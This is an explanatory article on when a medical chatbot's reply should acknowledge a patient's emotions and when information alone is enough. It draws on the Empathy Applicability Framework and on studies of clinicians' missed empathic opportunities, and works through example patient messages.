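# When should a medical chatbot acknowledge a patient's emotions, and when is an informational answer enough?

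## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

A medical chatbot is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers people's health questions in writing. Some patients ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Others write to their clinic, where a model may draft the reply for a doctor to check; Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, has added language models to its software. In either case, the reply can acknowledge what the patient is feeling or living through, or it can keep to the medical facts.

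Patient messages range from "What is the use of Tylenol?" to "I'm terrified about my recent diagnosis of cancer," two examples given in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (Randhawa, Raza and colleagues, 2026).

A chatbot that always answers in the same tone, warm or dry, will get either the Tylenol question or the cancer patient's message wrong. The Tylenol question needs only a sentence or two. Tylenol is a brand of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), and people take it for pain and fever. If the chatbot answers the cancer patient in the same way, with a definition of cancer and a list of common treatments, every word may be correct, but the patient didn't ask a question, and the reply ignores the terror they wrote to express. If the chatbot opens the Tylenol answer with "I'm so sorry you're going through this," someone who was only reading the label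 on a box may start to wonder whether the drug is for something worse than a headache.

### Terms for the reply and its errors

Acknowledgment means words in a reply that recognise the patient's feelings or situation, beyond answering the question, such as "That is frightening news, and I'm sorry." It comes in two forms, which Randhawa and colleagues define separately. An emotional reaction expresses warmth, compassion or concern, as in "I'm sorry you're going through this." An interpretation shows that the replier understands what the patient feels or is living through, and why, as in "With a diagnosis this recent, it makes sense that you are terrified." Because an interpretation has to fit the particular message, it shows more attention than an emotional reaction, which would suit almost any sad message, but it can also be wrong about what the patient feels.

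An informational answer, such as "Tylenol relieves pain and lowers a fever," gives facts or advice without acknowledging the patient's emotions. It can still be courteous and carefully worded.

A missed acknowledgment is a reply that gives only information when the message also called for a response to the person's emotion. *Characteristics of Physician Empathetic Statements During Pediatric Intensive Care Conferences* records a spoken example. A family member who was nervous about going home with a child's chest tube told the physician, "It scares me." The physician explained that without the tube the child would feel short of breath and might get an infection, which was relevant to the tube but didn't address the family member's fear.

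The opposite error is an unneeded acknowledgment, which is emotional language in reply to a message that called only for information, like the condolences over Tylenol. Making a chatbot warmer across the board will reduce missed acknowledgments but add unneeded ones, and making it drier will do the reverse. To reduce both errors, the chatbot has to get better at judging which messages call for acknowledgment.

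### What clinicians miss, and how researchers count it

Doctors faced this choice before chatbots existed, and for more than twenty years researchers have been counting the empathic opportunities that doctors miss. An empathic opportunity is a patient's statement to which a clinician could respond with empathy. An early definition, by Suchman and colleagues, included only direct and explicit descriptions of an emotion. *Empathic communication and gender in the physician–patient encounter* (Bylund and Makoul, 2002) widened it to clear statements of emotion ("I'm just scared because I never went through nothing"), progress ("We just got married") or challenge ("I just haven't had the energy to do my job as much anymore"). The wider definition therefore includes good news and statements that name no emotion.

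Randhawa and colleagues write that clinicians miss 70 to 90% of these opportunities, citing two studies. Morse and colleagues (2008) studied 20 recorded and transcribed consultations between lung cancer patients and thoracic surgeons or oncologists at a Veterans Affairs hospital in the southern United States, according to Medical Xpress' *Physicians often miss opportunities to show empathy* (2008). The doctors responded empathically to 39 of 384 opportunities, about 10%, and often moved on to biomedical questions instead. Half of the empathic replies came in the last third of the consultation, although patients raised their concerns evenly throughout. The other study, by Hsu and colleagues (2012), concerned HIV care. Randhawa and colleagues also cite it for the observation that clinicians pass over emotional openings to pursue the diagnosis.

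Those figures do not hold everywhere. In the intensive care conferences, physicians missed 26% of the opportunities families gave them. Bylund and Makoul watched 100 videotaped visits to general internists and found 233 opportunities to which the doctor had a chance to respond. The doctors met only 18 of them, about 8%, with denial or a perfunctory reply, such as an "uh-huh" while busy with something else.

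Much of this spread probably comes from differences in which replies researchers count as acknowledging a patient's emotions. Bylund and Makoul graded replies from 0 to 5 on the Empathic Communication Coding System (ECCS), which *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* has since adapted to written messages. Most of their doctors' replies (165) were graded level 3. This level, ECCS acknowledgment, covers restatements of what the patient said, but also questions, advice, offers of help and ten seconds or more of attentive listening. Some of these are plainly informational answers. Only 39 replies reached level 4 or 5, where the doctor confirms that the patient's feeling or difficulty is legitimate or shares a similar experience. If only those 39 count, the miss rate on the same tapes rises from 8% to 83%.

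The fair figure for missed acknowledgments in those visits lies somewhere between the two, since some of the level 3 replies did name the patient's feeling. *Examining the role of pre‐visit anxiety on patient uncertainty*, a study of breast cancer consultations, uses a stricter rule, under which the clinician misses an opportunity by carrying on with the discussion without explicitly acknowledging the emotion. So the 70 to 90% is better evidence that doctors, at least in some clinics, seldom put a patient's feelings into words than that they ignore most of what patients tell them.

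In the same study, Bylund and Makoul had to go through 168 tapes to find 100 visits with at least one opportunity. In the other 68 visits, about two in five, the patient made no clear statement of emotion, progress or challenge. Nobody graded what the doctors said in those visits, because the method starts from an opportunity and looks at what follows. It can therefore find missed acknowledgments but not unneeded ones.

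### What the acknowledgment is for

The National Cancer Institute's *A Framework for Patient-Centered Communication in Cancer Care* (2007) lists six functions that communication between patients and clinicians should serve: fostering healing relationships, exchanging information, responding to emotions, managing uncertainty, making decisions, and enabling patients to manage their own care. Responding to emotions and managing uncertainty are the most relevant to acknowledging a patient's feelings. *The development of PROmunication*, a paper on a training tool for cancer clinicians, describes responding to emotions as addressing distress directly, with words of understanding, legitimation, empathy and support. Managing uncertainty means telling the patient what is known and what is not, and admitting that some uncertainty will remain.

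A message can call for acknowledgment even if it contains no emotional words, because managing uncertainty is a separate function. Randhawa and colleagues give the example of a patient who is unsure about a cancer prognosis. The patient may phrase the question as a request for facts, but a reply that also recognises how hard it is not to know may still be better.

The functions overlap, which complicates any simple preference for warmth. According to the National Cancer Institute's framework, clinicians who give high-quality information may earn more trust, which may in turn lower the patient's anxiety. A clear informational answer can therefore be comforting in itself. But very anxious patients, according to the same framework, may have trouble taking information in. If some acknowledgment would have calmed them enough to follow the medical part, an answer without it could fail to inform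 them as well as seem cold.

That last step has some support. *Patient-Centered Communication in Cancer Care* (2007), the National Cancer Institute monograph that contains the framework, cites studies in which empathy reduced patients' anxiety and distress. It distinguishes empathy from reassurance, which has a mixed record. Reassurance can calm a patient who fears that an ordinary symptom means cancer. It may make things worse when it seems to dodge the patient's concern or comes before the patient has had a chance to voice it. A chatbot that answers the terrified patient with "try not to worry" may therefore do harm, even though the words are warm.

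### What is missing from a written message

The doctors in these studies could see and hear their patients, so they had more than words to go on. In Bylund and Makoul's study, students watched the videotaped opportunities and rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 5. Female patients averaged 3.41 and male patients 3.14, a modest difference, yet the women named an emotion no more often than the men, in about half of their opportunities. Bylund and Makoul presume that the extra intensity came through non-verbal channels. If so, a chatbot given only the patients' words would have missed it. In about half of the opportunities, the chatbot would also have had no named emotion to respond to.

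Researchers find emotional cues hard to identify even when they can replay a recording. *Three types of ambiguity in coding empathic interactions in primary care visits*, which draws on the health examinations of 322 adults, calls them "fuzzy". Patients can also hint at their emotions more often than they state them. In *Digital empathy in behaviour change interventions*, a study of how health coaches reply to patients' cues, 94 of the 121 cues were implicit. The coaches responded to 87% of the implicit cues and 89% of the explicit ones, so people can often recognize a hint. These rates are generous, though, because a cue counted as missed only if none of the coaches picked up on it.

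A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is worried can wait, since the worry may come out later in the visit, or ask and watch the patient's face. A chatbot often has only one message to go on and is expected to answer it in full. It can ask a question too, but it has to choose a tone for that reply, so it partly decides whether to acknowledge emotion before the patient says more.

A family doctor may also know the patient's history, for example that she never complains, or that her mother died of the disease she is asking about. A doctor who knows this will read "Should I have this lump looked at?" very differently, but a stranger's message seldom includes it.

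### Research that took the need for empathy as given

Computer scientists have worked on empathic language for years, but mostly on how to express empathy well or how to measure it, rather than when to express it. Randhawa and colleagues attribute this to the datasets. EmpatheticDialogues, a widely used benchmark from 2019, consists of conversations grounded in emotional situations, and a later dataset called ESConv consists of emotional-support conversations. Either one gives a model few examples of a person who just wants to know what a drug is for.

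EPITOME is a good example because it is careful work whose limits come from its setting. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* to measure empathy in online peer support, because older scales were made for face-to-face talk and did not fit. They took replies from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from 55 mental health forums on Reddit. Trained annotators read each reply next to the post it answered and graded it on three aspects of empathy, each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong).

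Two of the three are emotional reactions and interpretations, and Randhawa and colleagues adapted their own definitions from these. The third, explorations, covers questions about feelings the writer has not stated. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the grades with replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack:

| What the annotators graded | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
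| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that only gives advice ("Try talking to friends") or only states a fact scores 0 on all three, and so would a perfect answer to the Tylenol question. The annotators found no emotional reaction in 5,690 of the 10,143 pairs of post and reply, and no interpretation in 7,178. On a mental health forum, it is reasonable to see many of those zeros as missed acknowledgments, and Sharma and colleagues see a need there for training and feedback. On a general health service, a reply that scores 0 might be exactly right, but EPITOME has no separate score for such replies.

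"Everything will be fine" earns a point as a weak emotional reaction, but it is also the sort of early reassurance that the National Cancer Institute warns about. From a medical chatbot, it would also be an unsupported prognosis.

Evaluations of chatbots made the same assumption. *Large Language Models and Empathy* (Sorin, Brin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies, all published in 2023 and all including ChatGPT-3.5, a model long since superseded. Seven of the studies had a medical context. Most of the 12 used human ratings, automatic text metrics or psychological scales to judge how empathic or emotionally aware the output was, and the review reports no test of whether a patient's message called for empathy. It does mention complaints that chatbots gave overlong answers and repeated stock phrases of empathy too often. Those phrases may well include unneeded acknowledgments, but nobody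 could count them without a label showing whether each patient's message called for empathy. Randhawa and colleagues designed their Empathy Applicability Framework to supply that label before anyone writes the reply.

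## Signs that a message calls for acknowledgment

The Empathy Applicability Framework (EAF) lists cues to look for in a patient's message, with a definition and examples for each. Randhawa and colleagues published it in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

They drew 300 patient messages at random from two public collections, noted recurring themes, and turned these into cues. They revised the cues until the set covered the messages and each cue was distinct from the others. They then matched the cues to two of the National Cancer Institute's functions of communication, responding to emotions and managing uncertainty.

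*ChatDoctor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) had released both collections to train and test an early medical chatbot. About 100,000 conversations come from HealthCareMagic and about 10,000 from iCliniq, two websites where people ask doctors questions. The EAF's cues therefore reflect what real patients write, at least to a doctor they have never met. Li and colleagues ran the HealthCareMagic text through a grammar corrector, so some of the wording is not quite the patients' own.

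### Why there are two questions

Anyone labelling a message with the EAF decides whether it calls for an emotional reaction and whether it calls for an interpretation. If it calls for neither, an informational answer is enough. For each question, the EAF gives four cues for answering yes and four for answering no.

The distinction between emotional reactions and interpretations comes from Sharma and colleagues, who treat the first as the emotional side of empathy and the second as part of its cognitive side. They point out that earlier computer science research focused on warmth, although understanding matters more in mental health support. If empathy were judged with a single question, "I'm so sorry" would count as a full response to a patient who mainly wanted someone to understand their situation. Randhawa and colleagues left out Sharma's third category, explorations, because the patients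 in their data send one message and get one reply. In their view, the replier has to decide whether to acknowledge anything before probing further.

Neither question has graded answers. Randhawa and colleagues leave grades such as low, moderate and high to future work, which would require far more labelled messages. Two of the cues still require a judgment of degree, because they depend on an emotion being "severe" or symptoms being "serious".

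### Feelings in the patient's own words

The most obvious reason for a chatbot to offer an emotional reaction is that the patient states a strong negative emotion. The EAF's cue for such statements covers explicit, intense fear, frustration or anger about one's health, as in "I feel depressed and anxious like never before. I cannot sleep at night." This patient describes the feeling as part of the problem, so a reply about only the physical symptoms would leave part of the message unanswered.

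Few patients state their emotions directly. In *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, researchers coded 1,100 messages that patients had sent to family doctors in Pennsylvania. Only 100 contained a stated emotion, which was negative in 86 of them. That count is generous, because the coders also took capital letters, exclamation marks and "ugh" as signs of anger or frustration. They had also planned to rate intensity, but stopped because it was too hard to judge from text. A chatbot that waited for a stated emotion would therefore acknowledge emotion in fewer than one in ten of these messages, and would struggle to tell which emotions were severe.

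The EAF has a separate cue for distress that the reader has to infer from tone or description. In one example, Randhawa and colleagues infer anxiety from a patient who has been trying to conceive, thinks a test report "does not look right" and wants a second opinion. They tell labellers to look for emotional worry rather than medical concern, since almost everyone who writes to a doctor has a medical concern. Two of their other examples name a mild feeling ("a little alarmed", "a bit scared"), so in practice the cue also covers stated emotions that are too weak to count as severe.

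Patients in medical consultations hint at their emotions more often than they state them plainly, as people did in the health-coaching study. In *Patient Expression of Emotions and Neurologist Responses in First Multiple Sclerosis Consultations*, Del Piccolo, Pietrolongo and colleagues (2015) coded 88 recorded consultations in Italy and found 492 hints of an unpleasant emotion but only 45 clear statements of one. The most common hints (41%) were verbal, such as emphasis, metaphor or expressions of uncertainty. One patient said, "It felt like my head was going to explode." Another 26% were neutral mentions of stressful events or conditions that stood out from the rest of the story. Patients who had scored higher for anxiety on a questionnaire beforehand gave more hints and more clear statements, which suggests that the coders were detecting real emotion.

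Written messages can also express worry in a neutral tone. The coders in *Patient Centeredness in Electronic Communication* judged 262 of 373 patient messages neutral in tone but found some concern or worry in 149, so at least 38 of the neutral messages contained some concern or worry.

A request for a second opinion is weak evidence of anxiety by itself. The Italian patients who came for one expressed emotion about 28% less often than the others, and Del Piccolo and colleagues suggest that these patients were more concerned with technical matters such as other diagnoses and treatments. In the EAF's example, the patient's attempts to conceive and doubts about the report are better evidence of anxiety.

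### Feelings inferred from the situation

The remaining two cues for an emotional reaction apply even if the patient writes calmly. One is serious symptoms, which suggest a life-threatening condition or a chronic one that could greatly affect long-term health or quality of life. Randhawa and colleagues give the example of someone who has had numbness and weakness in their limbs for months and asks, "Could this be multiple sclerosis?" The other is concern for a close relation, which applies when someone writes on behalf of a person they feel protective of, such as a child or spouse. For example, a parent whose son has just started daycare reports a fever of 102.9°F and asks whether to take him to hospital. The reasoning is that most people in either writer's position would be afraid, even though neither mentions it.

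There is fairly good evidence that people close to a gravely ill patient are often anxious. *Exploring the anxiety, depression and perceived burden in advanced cancer* (Valentino, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) followed 190 patients with incurable cancer in Brazil, each with a family caregiver. At the start, 40.5% of the caregivers and 31.5% of the patients scored as anxious, and the caregivers' rate stayed higher than the patients' at every later interview. Caregivers may also be slow to admit strain, since only one of them ever answered yes when asked whether caring for the patient was a burden. *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Anxiety and Depression Among Primary Caregivers* reports that 52% of 200 people caring for children with blood cancers had symptoms of anxiety.

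A daycare fever is much less serious than leukaemia, though, and these studies do not show that a parent who asks about such a fever is distressed. Randhawa and colleagues don't have closer evidence either. They explain a similar example, about a son who has had headaches for a week, by citing a study of parents whose adult children have drug problems.

Serious illness is a weaker sign of distress than one might expect. *The prevalence of anxiety symptoms/disorders in cancer patients* (Amiri, 2024) pooled 84 studies and found a rate of 23%, though rates varied very widely between studies. Among Del Piccolo's patients, most of whom had multiple sclerosis or a first episode that can lead to it, 38% scored above the threshold for anxiety. A chatbot that assumed everyone with a frightening diagnosis was anxious in this sense would be wrong about most of them.

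Doctors who know their patients make the same mistake. Gouveia, Lelorain and colleagues (2015), in *Oncologists' perception of depressive symptoms in patients with advanced cancer*, asked 201 patients in France to rate their own distress from 0 to 10. Their oncologists, who had each seen the patient at least three times, then estimated the patient's rating. The oncologists overestimated distress in 49.3% of cases and underestimated it in 8.5%. Of the patients, 25.9% reported significant distress. The error rates imply that fewer than four in ten of the patients whom oncologists rated as significantly distressed had rated themselves that way.

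These figures aren't conclusive, because someone can score below a questionnaire's threshold and still be glad of a kind word. About half of the same French patients reached the cutoff for depression on another scale. People who have just noticed a symptom may also be more frightened than people who are well into treatment.

A better defence of the two cues is that an emotional reaction need not claim anything about the patient's feelings. "I'm sorry you've had to deal with this for months" is reasonable to write to a calm person with numb limbs, whereas "You must be terrified" is a guess, and the figures above suggest it would often be wrong. The EAF fits this distinction, since it counts serious symptoms and concern for a relation only towards an emotional reaction, not towards an interpretation. Even an emotional reaction needs care when nobody has made a diagnosis, because a patient who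 asks about multiple sclerosis may take heartfelt sympathy as confirmation that they have it.

### What calls for an interpretation

A message calls for an interpretation only if it contains something to understand. The simplest case is a feeling, stated or implied. It can be of any strength, unlike the cue for severe emotion. "I'm frustrated because my symptoms aren't improving" is an ideal example because it states both the feeling and the reason for it, so the replier can recognise both without guessing. "Nothing seems to be helping" implies the same feeling.

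Randhawa and colleagues also list "I have been in severe pain" as an explicit feeling, but pain is a sensation rather than an emotion, and a great many medical messages mention it. Their cue for symptoms that burden daily life is more useful. It applies when symptoms significantly affect the patient's emotional wellbeing or everyday functioning and the patient expresses or implies distress about this, as in "These migraines are making it impossible to enjoy my hobbies." A patient who only asks how to treat the same migraines may need the same medical advice, but their message doesn't meet this cue because the symptom alone is not enough.

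The older clinical scheme, the ECCS, is much looser on this point, since it counts a statement of challenge as an empathic opportunity even if the patient shows no distress. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* found empathic opportunities in 576 of 1,100 messages, and 539 of those included a challenge. One was from a patient who wanted a different skin cream because the current one didn't work. Under the EAF, that would probably be a routine request. The study's figure of just over half is therefore not an estimate of how many messages call for acknowledgment in the EAF's sense.

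Personal circumstances are another cue. These are social, environmental or personal situations, beyond the medical problem, that affect the patient's emotional state and wellbeing. One of the EAF's examples is a person who has recently moved to a different state, has not found a general practitioner and has not yet met a high insurance deductible, so they would have to pay for most care themselves. They do not mention a feeling, but the standard advice to see a doctor would be hard for them to follow, and repeating it without comment would suggest that nobody had read the message. Interpreting the patient's situation also has a practical use, because the replier can then look for cheaper or nearer care.

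The hardest cue to apply is distressing uncertainty, which is doubt, confusion or mistrust about one's health, treatment or future that leads to emotional distress. One example is "Will chemo be fatal?" Such doubt is worth taking seriously because people who feel more uncertain about an illness tend to be more anxious. *Towards a model of uncertainty distress in the context of Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (Freeston, Tiplady and colleagues, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of 32 studies that found a correlation of 0.44 between the two, and another that found a correlation of 0.43 between uncertainty and anxiety in caregivers of young people with chronic conditions. Those correlations are substantial for this kind of research, but a correlation of 0.44 means that uncertainty accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in anxiety, so many uncertain people are not especially anxious.

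Everyone who asks a medical question is uncertain about something, which is why the definition requires distress. Randhawa and colleagues' examples do not always meet that requirement. Their list for human labellers includes "Should my wife also get examined?" and "I am wondering if I should see a doctor," neither of which shows obvious distress. In their instructions to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that labelled the same messages, the question about the wife begins with "I feel lost." The people and the model were therefore given different standards. GPT-4o's stricter standard fits the definition better. Under the looser one, almost any request for advice could call for an interpretation.

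Freeston and colleagues define uncertainty distress as the negative emotions people feel about what is still unknown in a situation, and add that the certainty people want may not exist. Uncertainty about an illness can also come from a poor explanation or conflicting sources, and then a clear informational answer may remove the uncertainty and much of the distress. When nobody knows the answer, as with how long a remission will last, information can't help as much, and acknowledgment matters more.

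### When the two answers differ

The two questions will usually get the same answer, because a frightened patient's message tends to contain cues from both lists. One of Randhawa and colleagues' two human labellers marked both severe emotion and expressed feelings in 15% of the 1,296 messages. The other marked both concern for a relation and distressing uncertainty in 16%.

In one message, the writer asks what the raised values in their 39-year-old husband's blood test indicate and what precautions he should take. His SGPT and SGOT, two liver enzymes, are 101 and 98, and his triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, are high at 280. Randhawa and colleagues list this among their examples of messages that need no interpretation. The writer mentions no feeling, hardship or distressing doubt, so a chatbot that remarked on their state of mind would be inventing it.

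Whether the message calls for an emotional reaction is a separate judgment. The writer is asking on behalf of a spouse, and concern for a close relation is one cue that it does. The reply could then open with a few kind words about the husband and go straight on to the enzymes, without saying how worrying this must be. Some readers would leave out the kind words too, because the writer has the numbers and asks two precise questions, and the only evidence of worry is that the patient is the writer's husband. A chatbot that treats every mention of a family member as a sign of distress will produce many unneeded acknowledgments.

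Messages that call for an interpretation but not an emotional reaction are harder to find. Most cues for an interpretation require stated or implied distress, which is usually a reason for an emotional reaction too. The best candidates are messages about practical difficulties. The person who has moved to a new state and has no doctor may only be explaining why an appointment is awkward to arrange. "Since you don't have a doctor there yet, let's start with what you can do without one" would recognise that difficulty, and sympathy would add little.

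### A long message, sentence by sentence

Li and colleagues print a message from iCliniq that is more typical than these one-line examples because most of it is medical detail. The table shows how the EAF's definitions apply to each of the message's eleven sentences, in order.

| Sentence | What the patient writes | Emotional reaction? | Interpretation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A one-sided headache behind the right eye and temple, which does not happen often | No, a neutral description | No |
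| 4 | "fighting with heavy cold and cough" | No, an everyday figure of speech | No, nothing about the effect on daily life |
| 5 | It began late this morning and hurts more on coughing or bending over | No | No, pain without any stated burden |
| 6–8 | Two earlier headaches of the same kind, one of them four months ago | No, repeated but not clearly serious | No |
| 9 | Takes a CCB (probably a calcium channel blocker, for blood pressure) and Protonix (for stomach acid) | No | No, medical background only |
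| 10 | "I am scared of brain tumor" | Yes, stated fear | Yes, a feeling and its cause |
| 11 | "Please help" | Not on its own | Not on its own |

Both labels are yes because the tenth sentence contains a fitting cue, and one cue is enough even after nine neutral sentences. Without that sentence, both labels would probably change to no, since the rest of the message closely resembles an example about jaw pain that Randhawa and colleagues class as neutral. The outcome depends on six words out of about 110, near the end, where a hurried reader or a program that picks out medical keywords could easily miss them.

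The serious-symptoms cue is easy to misapply here. The patient fears a brain tumour, which would be serious, but the cue concerns what the symptoms suggest, and the doctor who answered on iCliniq thought sinusitis more likely. A labeller without medical training might have ticked the cue anyway. That would have made no difference, because the patient's stated fear is already enough to call for acknowledgment.

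In Randhawa and colleagues' data, human labellers and GPT-4o were more likely to answer yes to both questions when a message was longer. This is expected, because longer messages give patients more room to mention a worry or a difficulty at home. But length alone is a poor cue, as the first nine sentences about the headache show.

The iCliniq doctor addressed the possibility of a tumour by explaining why a sinus infection was more likely and how a tumour headache would differ. This may well have relieved the patient. But the doctor did not mention that the patient was scared, so the reply is a missed acknowledgment by the EAF's standard. Li and colleagues used doctors' replies from iCliniq as the reference answers when they compared their chatbot with ChatGPT. On this message, a model would therefore have scored best by closely matching a reply that did not acknowledge the patient's fear.

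## Messages for which information is enough

The iCliniq message about a headache would probably have needed only an informational answer if it hadn't included the sentence about a brain tumour. Messages that need only information are common, and Randhawa and colleagues give four cues for recognising them. An informational answer is enough only when the answer to both of the EAF's questions is no. By that rule, one of the two human labellers could have found an informational answer enough for at most 55% of the 1,296 messages, and the other for at most 39%.

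### The four cues

The simplest cue is a purely factual question, such as what Tylenol is for or whether people can outgrow a seafood allergy. Another is a question about routine health management, a minor health problem, or earlier advice, where the patient wants to know what to do: "I'm managing diabetes with insulin. How often should I check my blood sugar levels?" A third is a neutral description of symptoms from a patient who wants to know what is wrong, such as someone whose knee hurts on and off from exercise and who asks how to tell whether they have torn cartilage. The fourth is a hypothetical question, such as "What would happen if a person skipped their medication?"

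In all four cases, Randhawa and colleagues withhold emotional reactions because the patient has shown no emotion and the reply should stay focused on the medical facts. They withhold interpretations only if the patient also mentions no distressing experience or circumstance, to prevent what they call "over-empathizing". Their argument is about relevance, and they did not test how patients react to sympathy they do not need.

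All four definitions also require that the patient is not distressed or emotionally involved, so the type of request alone is not enough to identify these messages. For example, one patient asks whether a fracture should be strapped or put in a cast, and a parent asks whether to take a feverish son to hospital. Both want to know what to do, but only the parent's message calls for an emotional reaction. A chatbot can use the type of request to decide what information to give, but it has to look for feelings and circumstances separately.

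The labeller's choice among the four cues therefore matters little. Randhawa and colleagues class the knee question as a neutral symptom description when they judge emotional reactions and as routine management when they judge interpretations, and they conclude that it needs neither.

Some of their examples are less trivial than a question about Tylenol. Diabetes can do serious long-term damage, but the patient who uses insulin describes no symptoms and only wants a schedule, so the illness alone is not a reason for sympathy. Pain alone is not a reason either. Another writer hit their wrist on someone's elbow while playing around, and six hours later a vein still hurts. Randhawa and colleagues call this a neutral description, although the writer says the vein was "hurting really bad". Their sample reply suggests that the injury is a bruise, recommends ice and raising the wrist, and explains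 when to have it examined.

That is hard to reconcile with "I have been in severe pain. It hurts so bad getting out of bed," which they list as an explicit feeling. The difference is probably that a knock to the wrist should heal within days, whereas pain that makes it hard to get out of bed interferes with ordinary life.

A small change in the question can also change the label. One patient has taken a medication as prescribed, sees no improvement and asks, "Is there something I'm doing wrong?" Randhawa and colleagues think this calls for an interpretation, because the patient may be frustrated and blaming themselves. If the patient had instead asked whether to change the dose, the message would look like routine management.

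An informational answer can be personal. In another example, a patient's tonsil pain has gone after antibiotics, but something still feels stuck in the throat. The sample reply begins, "The residual sensation you're describing is common after a tonsil infection." It expresses no sympathy, but it refers to this patient's symptom and gives a reassuring fact.

### "Should I be concerned?"

The boundary is least clear when a patient asks whether something matters. Randhawa and colleagues say that neither kind of acknowledgment is needed for "I have swelling in my ankle after a long walk. Should I be concerned?" Yet they list "I am wondering if I should see a doctor" as distressing uncertainty, which calls for an interpretation. The wording alone might suggest the opposite, since the first message includes "concerned", a word for worry.

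"Should I be concerned?" is usually a way of asking whether something is serious, and patients use it whether or not they are upset. A patient who is "a little alarmed" by spotting after ovulation ends her message with "Is this cause for concern?" Randhawa and colleagues say the message calls for an emotional reaction because of her alarm, not her question. In the spreadsheet they gave their labellers, a 32-year-old with low blood pressure, constant tiredness and no energy asks whether to see a doctor and "should i worry about it?" That message is labelled as needing no emotional reaction because the question is purely factual.

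The message about the ankle might differ from the one in which the patient is wondering because it mentions a long walk. The walk gives a harmless explanation, so a reader assumes that little is at stake. The other sentence has no context, so a labeller has to imagine what led to it. In a real message, something would come before that sentence, and that context would be better evidence of whether to acknowledge emotion than the fact that the patient is wondering.

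Some clinical researchers would count the wondering as a hint of emotion. The Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES), which Del Piccolo and colleagues used for their multiple sclerosis consultations, includes expressions of uncertainty among verbal hints of hidden concerns. But someone who asks whether to be concerned about an ankle is uncertain too, so this would be a reason to treat both messages the same way.

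Randhawa and colleagues' stricter instructions to GPT-4o leave out the sentence about seeing a doctor, but they are not consistent either. They end with a worked example that consists only of "I'm not sure if this treatment is really working for me" and is labeled as needing an interpretation.

The wording of the two messages therefore doesn't distinguish them, and both should get an informational answer under the framework's definition, which requires distress. What comes before the question can change that. In "I've had this cough for two months, my father died of lung cancer, and I'm wondering if I should see a doctor," the first two clauses are more informative than the last.

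When the patient only wants to know whether to worry, a good informational answer deals with the worry directly. For the swollen ankle, it could explain that mild swelling after a long walk usually goes down with rest and the foot raised. It should add that swelling in one leg with a painful calf needs prompt attention because it can be a sign of a blood clot.

### Hypothetical questions

The hypothetical cue applies to questions asked without emotional involvement, but hypothetical wording can also hide that involvement. "What would happen if a person skipped their medication?" could come from a nursing student, or from someone who recently stopped taking their tablets and now feels unwell.

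The human labellers had little practice with such cases, since one used the hypothetical label for 95 messages and the other never used it. This is unsurprising, because the messages came from websites where people ask doctors about their own health. Users of a general chatbot may be more guarded. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit posts and comments about mental health conversations from the year after ChatGPT's release. Some users worried about the privacy of sensitive health information, and the paper cites earlier research in which people filtered or falsified personal details to avoid leaks. Users could easily hide that a question is about themselves by writing "a person" instead of "I", but the research does not show whether or how often they do.

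People may also ask a chatbot a factual question to check whether they can trust it. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 15 people read health scenarios and used a chatbot to find relevant information. Four thought it safer to give no personal details. Another five were willing to share some, but preferred to check first whether the chatbot's answers matched what they already knew. If the answers differed from what they expected, they disclosed nothing more. An accurate answer is the best reply to someone making this kind of check, because it may lead them to say what is really on their mind.

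Embarrassment seems to produce questions as well. In *Health Inquiry with AI* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people in mainland China played a character with a health problem and talked to a chatbot about it. They were more likely to ask questions when the problem was sensitive than when it was a general complaint or a mental health problem. One wrote, "What exactly are these small bumps? How can they go away?" Under the EAF's definitions, this would probably count as a factual question or a neutral description of symptoms. Zheng and colleagues attribute the questions to stigma and acute anxiety, and participants did comment that the symptom felt embarrassing. Participants voiced their worries much more often in the mental health scenarios. They were acting, though, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people with real symptoms.

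Cancer patients do something similar in conversation. *Exploring Communication Dynamics Between Patients and Healthcare Providers in Oncology*, a systematic review, found eleven studies in which patients communicated indirectly or nonverbally. Some patients hinted at a topic without addressing it, or brought up their emotions indirectly while discussing medical information.

Factual wording is therefore weak evidence that a person is calm, but it doesn't follow that the reply should acknowledge a worry. Acknowledgment would baffle the nursing student. It could be worse for the person who stopped taking their tablets, because they chose not to mention themselves and the reply would assume they were the patient anyway.

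Sympathy may not make people more forthcoming either. Zheng and colleagues compared chatbot replies with and without empathic wording. With empathic wording, participants typed five or six more Chinese characters per message on average, but they did not ask questions, voice concerns or volunteer details about their situation significantly more often. The experiment had 48 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

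A better reply answers the general question well enough to also help someone with a personal reason for asking. The reply about skipped medication could explain that the effect depends on the drug. Missing one dose often does little harm, but missing doses of a blood thinner or an epilepsy drug can be dangerous, and doubling the next dose is usually a bad idea. It could then add, "If you have a particular medicine in mind, tell me which one and how many doses, and I can be more specific." A worried patient can accept this offer without having to admit to anything first, and a student can ignore it.

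The details of a question can change how much the reply should allow for a personal reason. A question about "a person" who has missed three doses of warfarin since Friday is probably about someone real. When someone asks what would happen to a person who took a whole packet of paracetamol, the reply should include emergency instructions, since an overdose can need urgent treatment even when the person feels well. These instructions are still information, and the reply can phrase them conditionally.

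### A wider criterion for empathy

Researchers who use the ECCS would find far more messages that deserve an empathic response, because they would also count difficulties that patients mention without expressing distress. *A meta-narrative review of coding tools for healthcare interactions* gives the example "I struggle to reach 10.000 steps."

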